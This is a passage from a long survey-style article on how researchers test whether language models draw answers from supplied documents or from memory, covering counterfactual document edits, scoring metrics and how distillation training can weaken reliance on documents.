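Leakage is only a rough measure of recall, because it includes lucky guesses and leaves out false memories. One of the four parts of PFaithBench also uses contexts that contradict real-world facts, and its answer key follows the context, so if a model recalls the true answer, the test records an error and no leakage.

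Leakage also depends on how willing a model is to answer. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of complete and incomplete contexts, rewarding answers when the context was complete and abstention when it was incomplete. On questions that require several facts, leakage was 10% after training on an equal mixture. The copy trained only on complete contexts almost never abstained, and its leakage was 53%. The training mixture was the only intended difference, so most of the increase probably came from the model being more willing to answer, whether from memory or by guessing. A model with a low leakage score can therefore still know many of the answers.

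In the same experiments, it was hard to correct one error without causing the other. Training only on incomplete contexts made models abstain far too often, and roughly equal mixtures of complete and incomplete contexts gave the best results on pairs. It also mattered whether training included both versions of a question. In one run, the complete contexts came from questions requiring several facts and the incomplete ones from questions about a single passage. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 63% of the several-fact questions when evidence was missing, and abstained on 62% of the single-passage questions when it was present. It had apparently learned to decide whether to answer from the type of question instead of the evidence.

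Even a perfect score on such pairs would not show that a model took its answers from the context. A model could recall 1852, check whether the passage mentions that year, and answer only if it does. Its decision to answer would depend on the passage, but the answer would come from memory. Changing the year in the passage, instead of deleting it, could reveal this.

### Where the evidence makes most of the difference

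Removing the document is most informative when models know few of the answers. In MexRegQA, a test on financial regulation by Hu and colleagues, the retrieved text contained everything needed to answer 98 of the questions. Ten models answered between 16 and 36 of these correctly without the text, and between 95 and 98 with it.

Kimi-K3 answered 36 questions correctly both with and without the evidence, and the other 62 only with it. gpt-oss-120b answered 16 correctly both times and 79 only with the evidence, and got 3 wrong both times. No model answered a question correctly without the evidence but incorrectly with it.

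The closed-book prompt allowed models to abstain and the prompt with evidence did not, which may have inflated the gains. But the gains were 63 to 81 points, and the choice of prompt changed scores by at most 12.5 points on the 56 questions without documents, so the evidence must account for most of the improvement.

The result does not hold for every model. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, correctly answered 54 and 65 of the 98 questions with no evidence. They ran in a different agent setup, so the comparison is not exact. Still, on more than half of the questions, a correct answer from these models would do little to show that they had used the text.

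Hu and colleagues got the 98 questions by auditing a set of 135. For each of the 135, a search had returned text similar to the question, and they used AI agents to check whether that text contained the facts in the reference answer. For 35 questions, some or all of those facts were missing. At least one model had still answered nine of these correctly, and the original scoring had counted this as successful use of the evidence.

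The audit also suggests that a wrong answer does not always mean the model overlooked evidence in its documents. Two models had both failed on the same 16 questions despite receiving documents. The auditing agents judged that the documents lacked the answer in 13 cases, that the reference answer was out of date in one, and that the other two questions were badly constructed. However, the agents could see which answers had been marked wrong, and no human expert has checked their labels, so they may have been too quick to blame the documents.

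### Four conditions for the same questions

An error can mean that the document lacks the answer, that the model did not find it, or that the model found it and could not use it. Xia separates these possibilities by giving a model the same questions under four conditions:

1. No evidence, which measures what the model can answer alone.
2. The full context, in which the evidence sits among other text.
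3. Retrieved evidence, a short selection made by a search method.
4. "Oracle" evidence, which contains only the passages that human annotations mark as supporting the answer.

The score in the fourth condition indicates how much the evidence can help when the model does not have to look for it. For the full or retrieved context, Xia then calculates how much of that benefit the model obtains:

(score with the context − score with no evidence) / (score with oracle evidence − score with no evidence).

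On 200 questions from HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B scored an F1 of 0.24 with no evidence, 0.73 with the full context, 0.59 with retrieved evidence and 0.77 with oracle evidence. The full context provided about 94% of the gain from oracle evidence, and the retrieved evidence about 66%. (Xia averages the ratio over groups of similar questions, which gives 91% and 64%.) Retrieval probably missed some of the facts these questions require.

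Artificial documents produced the opposite pattern. Three models scored almost zero with no evidence and at least 0.90 with the relevant passage alone (oracle evidence), but only 0.51 to 0.54 with the full documents. In a related test, models obtained between 79% and 100% of the benefit of the evidence when the documents were about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but only about 15% at 32,000 tokens. Comparing full documents with no documents would have shown a modest benefit, but not that the models had difficulty finding the evidence.

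The protocol measures only changes in behaviour, as Xia stresses. It also stops working when the model already knows the answers, because the ratio is meaningful only if the model scores higher with oracle evidence than with no evidence. A model that knew every answer would get the same score in all four conditions, and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. For each of the three models, oracle evidence did not improve the score on 9 or 10 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. All of these groups were comparison questions, which often name both possible answers, and the models already scored 0.70 to 0.78 on them with no evidence.

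## How is a document altered, and how is the response scored?

If a model can answer a question without a document, removing the document reveals little about whether the model read it. Researchers can learn more by altering the document so that it supports a different answer, but the result depends on how they edit it and how they count the replies.

### Swapping one name for another

Longpre and colleagues developed the method that most later work has copied or tried to improve. Their program starts with a question, a passage and the correct answer:

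1. It finds questions whose answer is a named entity. Software labels each answer as a person, date, number, organization or location, and the program discards the rest.
2. It chooses a replacement for the answer under one of four rules, called substitution policies.
3. It replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage and records the replacement as the new correct answer.

One of their questions is "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", and the passage names Saint Peter as the guard. The policies give different replacements:

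| Policy | Where the replacement comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | Another answer of the same type in the same question set | Mary Quant |
| Popularity substitution | An entity of the same type from the database Wikidata, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations |
| Alias substitution | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter |

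To check the results, people read 80 to 100 passages of each kind. They judged 84% of the corpus substitutions grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. When they marked the words that answered the question, they chose the substituted answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers. Because people don't always give the answer that the test counts as correct, a model should not be expected to score 100%.

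Alias substitution replaces a name with another name for the same thing. This leaves the meaning unchanged, so it works as a control. Either name is a correct answer, yet the model in this experiment gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were correct but worded in a way that the strict scoring did not recognize, and others were real errors.

For the main experiments, Longpre and colleagues took T5, a family of models small by today's standards, and trained it further on questions people had typed into Google. With corpus substitutions, the model rarely gave the altered answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about news gave it up to 75% of the time.

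Larger models kept the original answer more often. Among replies that gave either the original or the altered answer, the share giving the original rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This happened both on questions from the training data and on new questions whose answers had appeared there. Models trained with retrieved passages that often lacked the answer were also more likely to ignore the passage later, presumably because they had learned not to rely on it for the answer.

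Adding substituted passages to the training data reduced the original answer's share from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose by 7 points for questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4 points for news questions, but fell by 6 points for the training questions.

These figures mostly reflect answers that the models memorised during the extra training. On questions whose answers had not appeared in that training, the original answer's share was only 1.5% before the remedy. Current tests usually concern what a model learned from its much larger general training, so the 2021 percentages are a poor guide to how often today's models ignore documents.

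Entity substitution is still used, for example to build the training data in *Faithfulness-QA* (2026). An automatic check of 200 edited passages found that all of them contained the new name and none contained the old one. The paper describes such checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a passage can pass them and still read unnaturally.

### Several contexts for one question

An altered passage tests only one kind of response. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2023) gave each question up to four contexts. For "What country shares borders with both Belarus and Romania?", the contexts were a passage about Ukraine, the same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine", no passage, and an unrelated passage about a Hindu epic. They trained models to give two answers, one from the context and one from memory. The answer from memory should always be "Ukraine". The answer from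 the context should be "Ukraine" for the original passage, "Brazil" for the altered one, and "unanswerable" for the other two contexts.

A standard model trained only on original passages was right on 79% of the original test passages and 67% of the altered ones. The two-answer model trained on all four contexts scored 78% and 85%. A two-answer model trained to abstain but never shown altered passages abstained on only 36% of unrelated passages. Adding altered passages to its training raised this to 99%.

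An answer labelled as coming from memory can still be influenced by the passage the model was given. When asked "Who is the guy on Keeping Up with the Kardashians?" with a passage about Jonathan Cheban, the model gave Scott Disick as its answer from memory. When the passage named Jason Momoa instead, its answer from memory became Kanye West. Asking without a passage is therefore the safer way to find out what a model remembers.

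Li, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, used a similar set of contexts but a different rule for irrelevant ones. They expect the model to give the answer it would have given with no context, whereas Neeman and colleagues expect it to reply that the question is unanswerable. Either rule is reasonable, but evaluators have to tell the model which one applies before they can count a reply as an error.

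### Writing a new passage

Swapping names in a passage can leave other details that still point to the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." Given this sentence and asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have taken the monument as evidence that the sentence was wrong.

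They therefore had a language model write whole passages against each model's own stated beliefs:

1. They ask the model a question with no document and have it write a passage supporting its answer. If it says that Demis Hassabis is the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, that is the belief to contradict.
2. They choose a different answer, such as Jeff Dean, and ask ChatGPT to write a passage supporting it.
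3. Another model checks that each passage supports its intended answer. In a manual check of 200 examples, this model was right 99% of the time.
4. They show the first model its own passage and ask again. If its answer changes, they discard the question, because the belief was not firm.

On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the last step found inconsistent answers 3.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 16.6% of the time for Vicuna-33B, an open model.

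The new passages were much more persuasive than the swapped names, even for the same models. When two generated passages both contradicted GPT-4's own answer, it kept that answer in only 9% of the cases where it gave either its own answer or the passages' answer. When one passage supported its answer and one opposed it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time. Xie and colleagues concluded that models in earlier work had kept their own answers so often partly because the edited passages were incoherent.

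*A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fakepedia, a set of false encyclopedia paragraphs. The researchers started with facts that an older model, GPT2-XL, could complete correctly, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They changed these facts to produce 21,308 false statements, then had a language model write a paragraph implying each one. In a harder version, the reader must combine two false statements to reach the answer.

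The test offered two choices, the true answer and the one the paragraph supported. GPT-4 Turbo chose the paragraph's answer only 1% of the time, or 28% when told to rely solely on the paragraph. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, chose it 90% of the time without that instruction and 92% with it.

The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, and they tested different kinds of knowledge. Fakepedia uses facts that even a weak model could recall. GPT-4 had answered 49% of the PopQA questions wrongly with no passage, and Xie and colleagues kept wrong beliefs in their test. Some of their "conflicting" passages were therefore true, such as one naming Otto Preminger as producer of the film *The Cardinal*. A model may give up an uncertain or mistaken belief more easily than a well-known fact.

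### Altering a document and its summary

The same approach works for summaries, where there is no question to answer. Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, replaced a name in both a document and its reference summary. They chose names that a model could predict from the beginning of the summary without the document. If "Daniel Radcliffe" became "Rupert Grint", they also changed "Daniel" and "Radcliffe" where either appeared alone.

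One score is the probability of the original name given the original document, minus the probability of the new name given the altered document. The score is zero when the two probabilities are equal. On a set of news articles, the summarization model PEGASUS scored 0.55 when the new names were fairly plausible under the model and 0.63 when they were implausible.

Song and colleagues also tested methods for making summaries agree better with their documents. One of these, CLIFF, improved agreement on the original documents but left the score for plausible new names almost unchanged, at 0.547 against 0.552, so it did not help the model adapt when the facts changed.

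### Editing a scientific paper

Many questions about scientific papers have a finding as their answer rather than a name, for example that a treatment made results worse or that one method beat another. Xu and colleagues therefore defined six types of edit, each with its own requirements.

| Type of edit | Example | What the editor must check |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Method A → Method B | The new entity is of the same kind, and no later phrase still refers to the old one |
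| Number | 4.2 → 2.4 points | Units and precision match, and the table agrees with the text |
| Direction | improves → degrades | The opposite verb fits the sentence |
| Polarity | supported → not supported | Every phrase that depends on the negation changes too |
| Comparison | A > B → B > A | The measure and the things compared stay the same |
| Set | {A, B} → {A, C} | The set has the same size and kinds of members |

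Suppose a paper reports that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 points, and a question asks for the size of the improvement. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Collect the evidence.** Start with the passage that annotators marked as the answer, and add any sentences that refer to it or depend on it.
2. **Identify the fact.** Record the answer as a number with a unit, and find the smallest statement that determines it.
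3. **Propose a new value.** The new value, such as 2.4 points, must be plausible and must differ from every form of the old answer in the paper.
4. **Update dependent statements.** If another sentence in the evidence repeats the figure, change it too. The question, headings, citations and unrelated text stay the same.
5. **Validate automatically.** Check that nothing still supports the old answer, that the edit adds no contradiction, and that a checker given only the document finds the new answer.
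6. **Review by hand.** People inspect the test pairs without seeing any model's output. Once testing begins, they discard ambiguous pairs instead of repairing them.

The rule against late repairs stops researchers from adjusting an edit after seeing which model it favours. Editing a document keeps most of the original text, unlike writing a new passage, so fewer differences could explain a change in the answer. But it also limits the test to questions with short answers that fit one of the six types.

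### What the control documents rule out

A model's answer may change after an edit because of the new fact, or because the model is sensitive to any change in the text. Xu and colleagues make three other versions of each document to tell these two causes apart.

The **paraphrase** rewords the key evidence without changing the facts, so the answer should stay the same. If accuracy falls as much on the paraphrase as on the altered document, the change in wording could explain the fall. Before any further training, Qwen3-4B answered 49.0% of questions correctly with the original documents, 48.7% with the paraphrases and 44.5% with the altered ones, so rewording had almost no effect on its average accuracy.

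The **irrelevant insertion** adds paragraphs from another paper, matched for length, section type and broad topic. The answer should again stay the same. If it does, extra length and distracting material are unlikely to explain changes in the answer under other alterations.

**Evidence deletion**, described earlier, checks whether the model abstains when the key evidence is missing. Here the researchers also remove everything that depends on that evidence. Abstaining shows that the model doesn't answer regardless of whether the evidence is there. Qwen3-4B abstained on only 22% of these documents.

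If a model changes its answer when the fact changes, keeps it under the other two edits, and abstains after deletion, that is good evidence that its answers depend on the relevant fact. These controls don't rule out the shallow copying described earlier.

### Deciding which answer a model gave

A scoring program has to sort each reply into the original answer, the altered answer or something else. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match, which sometimes counted a correct answer as something else, as when the model wrote "the astros" and the original answer was "the Houston Astros". But when they read 40 of the replies counted as something else after corpus substitutions, only 7.5% were versions of the original answer. In 47.5% the model had invented an answer, such as "the oiled bird" when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile".

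Later studies match answers more flexibly. Li and colleagues accept a reply if it contains more than 80% of the words in the altered answer, ignoring common words. Xu and colleagues store accepted alternative names for each answer and convert numbers to the same unit. If a reply gives both the original and altered answers without choosing between them, they count it as wrong.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these problems but can hide confusion, because with only two options a confused model still has to pick one, and random guessing scores about 50%. On the harder Fakepedia questions, GPT-4 Turbo chose the paragraph's answer exactly half the time when told to rely on the paragraph. Monea and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been guessing. Xie and colleagues add "Uncertain" as a third option.

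### Scores from counts

The table below gives made-up results for two models. Each answered 100 questions twice, once with the original document and once with an altered one.

| With the original document | With the altered document | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Original answer | 24 | 8 |
| Right | Altered answer | 48 | 44 |
| Right | Something else | 8 | 28 |
| Wrong | Original answer | 2 | 2 |
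| Wrong | Altered answer | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Something else | 12 | 12 |

Among the questions that a model answered correctly at first, let *k* be the number where it kept the original answer, *s* the number where it switched to the altered answer, and *r* the number where it gave something else. Let *t* be the number of questions it got wrong at first but answered correctly with the altered document, and *N* the total number of questions. The usual scores are:

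| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | (*k* + *s* + *r*) / *N* | 80% | 80% |
| Counterfactual accuracy | (*s* + *t*) / *N* | 54% | 50% |
| Persistence rate | *k* / (*k* + *s* + *r*) | 30% | 10% |
| Memorization ratio | *k* / (*k* + *s*) | 33% | 15% |
| Pair accuracy | *s* / *N* | 48% | 44% |

Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, so it is never lower than the persistence rate, which Xu and colleagues call bypass. Some studies count all replies instead. *SI-FACT* (2025), for example, reports the share that match the context and the share that match the model's memory. If we treat the original answer as the one in memory, these would be 54% and 26% for model A.

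Pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if the model answers correctly with both documents. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applies the same rule to larger groups of similar examples and calls the resulting measure contrast consistency. As with scores with and without a document, the separate accuracies for the two documents do not determine pair accuracy. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) works out which consistency scores are possible at a given accuracy.

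### When the scores disagree

Model B keeps the original answer a third as often as model A, so it looks much better on persistence rate, but it looks slightly worse on counterfactual accuracy. It usually drops the old answer when the document changes, though it often fails to find the new one.

The persistence rate comes closer than counterfactual accuracy to measuring whether a model's answer depends on the document. Of the 80 questions that each model answered correctly at first, model A changed its answer on 56 after the edit and model B on 72. If the models always give the same answer to the same prompt, the edit caused all of those changes. Counterfactual accuracy also requires the new answer to be the one that the altered document supports. A model that replies "I don't know" to every altered document has a persistence rate of zero and a counterfactual accuracy of zero.

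Xu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B. Adding altered documents to one method's training data reduced the persistence rate from 35.8% to 27.2%, but counterfactual accuracy also fell, from 39.2% to 38.5%. After accounting for original accuracy, this means the model kept a correct original answer on about 14% of all questions instead of 19%. On balance, the answers it gave up did not become correct altered answers.

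Xu and colleagues point out another difficulty in comparing persistence rates. Each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly at first, so two models' rates may cover different questions. To measure the effect of training, Xu and colleagues also subtract the change in original accuracy from the change in counterfactual accuracy. A negative result means training helped less, or did more harm, on altered documents.

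None of these scores accounts for whether the document is true. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) separates questions where only the document has the correct answer from those where only the model's memory does, and scores accuracy on each group.

### Scores from probabilities

Counting answers misses changes that are too small to alter the model's first choice. Suppose that, without a document, models A and B both give Germany a probability of 90% in the wartime example, and Taiwan and Japan 5% each. Both then receive the passage edited to say Taiwan:

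| | Germany | Taiwan | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model A, altered passage | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Model B, altered passage | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Both models still give Germany a higher probability than Taiwan, so every score based on counts is the same for both. The persuasion score of Du and colleagues, defined earlier, does reflect the change in probabilities, but it is 0.69 for both models because it measures how much the probabilities move and not whether they move towards Taiwan.

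Du and colleagues also define a susceptibility score, which measures how easily contexts in general change the answer to a question. It averages the persuasion score *ψ* over possible contexts *c*, weighted by how likely each context is:

*χ*(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) *ψ*(*c*, *q*).

If an agreeing passage raises Germany to 99% and divides the rest equally, its persuasion score is 0.07. If the agreeing and altered passages are equally likely and are the only ones considered, the susceptibility score is the average of 0.07 and 0.69, or 0.38. (The full definition compares each context with the model's average over all contexts, not with a prompt that has no document. The score is then the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.)

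Du and colleagues estimated these averages from 600 contexts for each type of question. In one Pythia model, susceptibility was significantly lower for questions about real people, places and things than for questions about invented ones in 73 of 122 types of open question. The highest susceptibility scores also fell as the memorization ratio rose. But where the model usually changed its answer, susceptibility could be high or low, because a small change in probability can change an uncertain answer.

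Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, add a direction. Their targeted persuasion score measures how much closer the context brings the model to a chosen answer. In the simplest version, it is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it:

*p*(target | *c*, *q*) − *p*(target | *q*).

The score runs from −1 to 1. With Taiwan as the target, model A scores 0.40 and model B scores zero.

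The general version also gives credit for getting closer to the target. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution over answers into another. The researcher sets the distance between each pair of answers. The score is the Wasserstein distance to the target without the context minus the distance with it. Suppose a review supports a film rating of 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, and adding the review moves the model's answer from 4 to 8, each with probability 1. The simple score is zero because the probability of 9 has not changed. If adjacent ratings are 1/9 apart, the Wasserstein distance falls from 5/9 to 1/9, so the general score is 4/9, or about 0.44.

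Nguyen and colleagues gave models nine positive film reviews and one negative one, and varied the position of the negative review. It had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle. This pattern appeared in the general score at all four model sizes tested, but not in the ratings the models gave, so scoring only the chosen answers can miss such effects.

Computing these scores requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not fully provide. Both studies also used only the probability of the next token, so two answers that begin with the same token can be hard to tell apart. Using only the next token is also a problem for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because the next token begins the reasoning. For such models, researchers usually have to count final answers, or sample many replies to estimate the probabilities.

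## Can training raise accuracy while the document matters less?

Training can raise a model's accuracy while the document has less effect on its answers, and an evaluation that uses only agreeing documents will show the result as an improvement. Xu and colleagues found this by testing small models on original and altered scientific papers before and after training.

### Learning from a teacher's feedback

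Their main training method is on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher":

1. The student receives a question and a document, and writes a response.
2. At each point in the response, the teacher receives the same question and document plus the student's words so far, and gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

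The loss at each point is Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *r*(*v*)], summed over all possible tokens *v*, where *p* is the student's probability and *r* is the teacher's. It has the same form as the persuasion score described earlier, but compares two models instead of two prompts.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide to the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the teacher to a chess coach who grades every move. In reinforcement learning, the player usually learns only who won. Distillation also takes less compute. The guide cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, whose model scored 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that because the student practises on its own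 responses, it also gets guidance after its own mistakes, which a fixed set of teacher answers might never include. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a core technique for the later stages of training, so a side effect could reach many models.

The teacher's feedback does not depend on how the student produced its words. When a document agrees with the student's memory, the student can match the teacher just as well by recalling the answer as by reading it in the document.

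### Better on original papers, worse on altered ones

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as the student and a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family as the teacher. The questions came from QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing. Xu and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. One trained the student on correct answers alone, and the other trained it on the teacher's written reasoning wherever that ended in a correct answer. The table gives the results in percent, with their proposed repair (described below) in the last row.

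| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Persistence rate | Abstention after evidence deletion | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 69.8 |
| Correct answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 19.2 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 14.4 | 57.0 |
| Distillation on paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 19.1 | 65.4 |

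On-policy distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the altered papers by 5.3. The gap between the two grew from 4.5 to 13.2 points. This 8.7-point increase, the paired interaction, has a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 12.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same pattern appeared on PeerQA, which takes its questions from peer reviews of scientific papers. There the 4B student gained 2.1 points on original papers and lost 2.6 on altered ones, an interaction of 4.7 points. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, gained 2.6 points and lost 3.4 on QASPER, and gained 2.9 and lost 4.5 on PeerQA. PeerQA has only 579 questions, so a change of two points is a dozen questions at most. All four results come from small models of one family answering questions about scientific papers, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model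 or with other kinds of document.

The two persistence rates, 20.1% and 35.8%, cover different sets of questions, for the reason given earlier. Even as a share of all questions, the model kept a correct original answer after the edit more often, rising from about 10% to about 19%.

### Stronger memories, more persistence

If distillation strengthens recall, its effect should be largest where the student already favored the original answer. Xu and colleagues checked this with the quarters described earlier, which sort the questions by the untrained student's preference. These are the persistence rates in percent:

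| Training | Weakest preference | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 16 | 21 | 29 |
| On-policy distillation | 17 | 24 | 34 | 49 |
| Distillation on paired documents | 14 | 19 | 25 | 35 |

Distillation added 5 points in the weakest quarter and 20 in the strongest. Where the student had a strong preference, the distilled model kept almost half of its correct answers after the paper stopped supporting them. This fits the earlier simplified account, in which training on agreeing documents can strengthen memory's contribution, *u*, without strengthening the document's, *v*. But this is a correlation, and the questions on which the student had strong preferences may differ in other ways, such as having more predictable answers.

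The four increases average 11.5 points, which is less than the overall rise of 15.7. The remainder presumably reflects a change in which questions the model got right. After distillation, more of its correct answers seem to have come from questions where it already had a strong preference, and persistence is highest on those questions. Accuracy for each quarter would show whether this explanation is right.

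### What the control documents add

The loss on altered papers appeared when an edit changed the answer. Accuracy on the paraphrased papers rose from 48.7% to 51.9%, almost as much as on the originals, and most of the gain also remained when irrelevant paragraphs were inserted. The loss is therefore probably not due to a general sensitivity to changes in the text.

When the key evidence was missing, the distilled model abstained 14.4% of the time instead of 22.0%. It may have recalled more answers or just been more willing to guess. Training can make a model guess more: in *EchoSpec* (2026), reinforcement learning on search tasks cut a model's abstention after evidence deletion from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. The reward did not penalize wrong answers, so any guess with some chance of being right was better than abstaining. But a guess would rarely match an original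 answer that is a name or a number, so guessing is a poor explanation for the higher persistence rate in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

The distilled model's explanations also got worse. The share of its claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%. In a separate sample, checked by experts who did not know which model had written each claim, the error rate rose from 28.5% to 38.3%. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for distilled medical reasoning. Answers became more accurate, but the factual error rate rose by at least 15 percentage points in every kind of reasoning step it examined, from proposing a diagnosis to ruling one out.

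### Training on pairs of documents

The proposed fix trains the student on two versions of each paper, the original and one edited to support a different answer. The student responds to each version separately, and the teacher gives feedback on both. An added loss, the margin term, rewards the student for preferring the answer that the current document supports.

Let *s*(*a* | *D*) be the average log-probability per token that the student gives to answer *a* when it has document *D*. For each document, the penalty is

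max(0, *m* − *s*(supported answer | *D*) + *s*(other answer | *D*)),

where *m* is the required lead, set at 0.20. Suppose the altered paper reports an improvement of 2.4 points and the original reported 4.2. If the student, given the altered paper, scores "2.4" at −1.0 and "4.2" at −0.9, the penalty is 0.20 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.30. It falls to zero once "2.4" leads by 0.20. A student that ignored the documents would give each answer the same score under both versions, so a lead for one answer would count against it on the other paper. Its two penalties could never total less than 0.40.

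With paired training, the 4B student kept 85% of the accuracy gain from standard distillation on QASPER and recovered 66% of the loss on altered papers. Across both datasets and both student sizes, the ranges were 80% to 85% of the gain and 54% to 66% of the loss. Extra training material does not explain this, because standard distillation used two ordinary documents for every pair.

The repair was partial, since the QASPER student still had lower counterfactual accuracy, higher persistence, less abstention and fewer supported claims than before any training. In the quarter with the strongest preferences, it kept 35% of its correct answers after the edit, compared with 29% before training.

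Much of the improvement in counterfactual accuracy came from the margin term. Adding altered papers to the training data did not improve this accuracy without the term, as described earlier, but with it accuracy rose from 38.5% to 42.7%. Training on the correct answers for both versions, without a teacher, gave 42.0%, although accuracy on the original papers was then only 50.5%.

The teacher's feedback was not enough, possibly because the teacher itself favors the original answer when it receives an altered paper. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) guards against this by using an edited passage for training only if the teacher gives the altered answer and the passage makes that answer more likely. The paper aims to distill models from very few examples, and its pairs also improved ordinary accuracy. With 32 pairs from a trivia test, students from the T5 family scored 8.8 points higher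 on average than students trained only on unedited passages.

### Does other training have the same effect?

An earlier study, *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. During this training, the share of Llama2-7B's answers that followed a contradicting context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell back to about 35%, while the model's average score on standard tests kept improving.

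They traced the fall to training examples whose context repeated what the model already knew. Early in training, the model's largest errors are on examples it cannot answer without the context, so it learns to use the context. Once those errors shrink, it can still improve on the other examples by relying more on memory. When they removed the quarter of examples whose responses were easiest to predict without the context, the fall almost disappeared, but scores on standard tests were lower.

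Adding altered passages to the training data helped on a test that resembled them, but not on one that asked for unexpected endings to famous quotations. It also cut accuracy on SQuAD, the reading test described earlier, from 76% to 62%. Training on Xu and colleagues' pairs may have avoided such a large drop because every altered paper appeared alongside its original.

Training with documents can also make a model rely on them more. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents for each question. Models trained with more documents from the question's own field did better when tested with supporting documents, but worse with misleading documents or none. This is compatible with the findings of Xu and colleagues, who compared each student with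 itself before training rather than with models trained on irrelevant documents. The content matters too, since a model benefits more from using a document that supplies missing knowledge than one that repeats what it can recall.

A fall in reliance may also depend on how the context presents the new fact. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared models before and after instruction tuning. Given a bare false sentence such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", Llama-3.2-3B followed it 67.5% of the time before tuning and 26.3% after. When several sentences supported the same falsehood, the rates were 98.3% and 95.4%. Rejecting an unsupported falsehood is arguably an improvement, but it is a less natural explanation for Xu and colleagues' results, because they edited whole papers to support the new answer consistently.

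Reinforcement learning does not always favor memory either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works but repeated failure is a reason to try another. After two failures, when switching had become the better choice, reinforcement learning raised the probability of switching from 56% to 77%. But when the models' earlier training had shown a timely switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and switching became even rarer. Agreeing documents create an extreme version of this problem, because on questions that a model already knows, training with them never rewards it for giving up its remembered answer.

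### Choosing a method by its accuracy

Developers often try several training methods and keep the one with the best test score. In Xu and colleagues' first table of results, the untrained model and the three standard methods rank in exactly opposite orders on original and counterfactual accuracy. A developer choosing by original accuracy would pick on-policy distillation, which did worst on altered papers, abstention and supported claims. They would also reject the repaired version because it was half a point less accurate. Choosing methods by their scores with agreeing documents can therefore unintentionally favor models that rely less on their documents.

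The two kinds of accuracy can also rise together. In another variant, Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer. Original accuracy rose to 60.6% and counterfactual accuracy to 52.6%, while persistence fell to 14.8%, all better than before training. Someone choosing by original accuracy would have picked the right method in this case, but the method requires a person to mark the key passage in every training document.

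A developer can guard against a bad choice of model by including altered documents in the tests used for selection, if the requirement is strict enough. Xu and colleagues used a version of this safeguard. For each model, they tested the saved copy with the highest original accuracy among those that met a set standard on altered papers. The distilled student they selected still lost 5.3 points of counterfactual accuracy.

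## Do examples in a prompt teach the model the task?

Correctly labelled examples in a prompt are usually agreeing context, because a model that recognizes a familiar task can label the next case without learning anything from the examples. Researchers change the labels to test whether the labels affect the model's answer.

### One prompt with four sets of labels

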